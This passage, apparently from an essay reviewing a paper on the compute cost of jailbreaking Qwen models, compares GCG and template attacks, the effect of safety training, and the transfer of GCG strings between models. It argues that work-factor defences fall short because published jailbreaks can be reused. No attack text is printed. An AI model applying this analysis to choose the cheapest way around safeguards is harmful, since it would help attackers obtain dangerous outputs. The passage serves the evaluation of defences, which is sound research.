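| Qwen3-4B after safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much effort with GCG but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Attackers can choose their method, so the attack that takes the least effort matters most. Safety training raised that minimum effort by only 16% on Qwen3-4B. An average over requests can also hide weak spots. After safety training, the effort needed for a template attack varied about fivefold between types of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end.

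The absolute figures need some care because, by the paper's own formula, one call to the judge model should take about 30 teraFLOPs, which is more than several of the totals in the table. None of the three attacks adapts to a defence, so a determined attacker might need less compute.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

One could accept every objection so far and still defend a fixed set, because a defence does not have to be unbreakable to be useful. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue on these grounds that a defender should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than make them impossible. A fixed set that removes the easy, well-known attacks could do that even if its coverage is poor.

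I think this is right in principle, but the amounts of compute in the table are far too small. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second completes 24.5 teraFLOPs in about a quarter of a second. Attackers can also share the work. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without doing any optimisation themselves.

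Suppose a better set raised the minimum compute for an attack from 20 to 20,000 teraFLOPs, and every request needed its own attack. On the same processor, a spammer who wants a million harmful outputs would need more than six years instead of about two days, but someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon would need 200 seconds.
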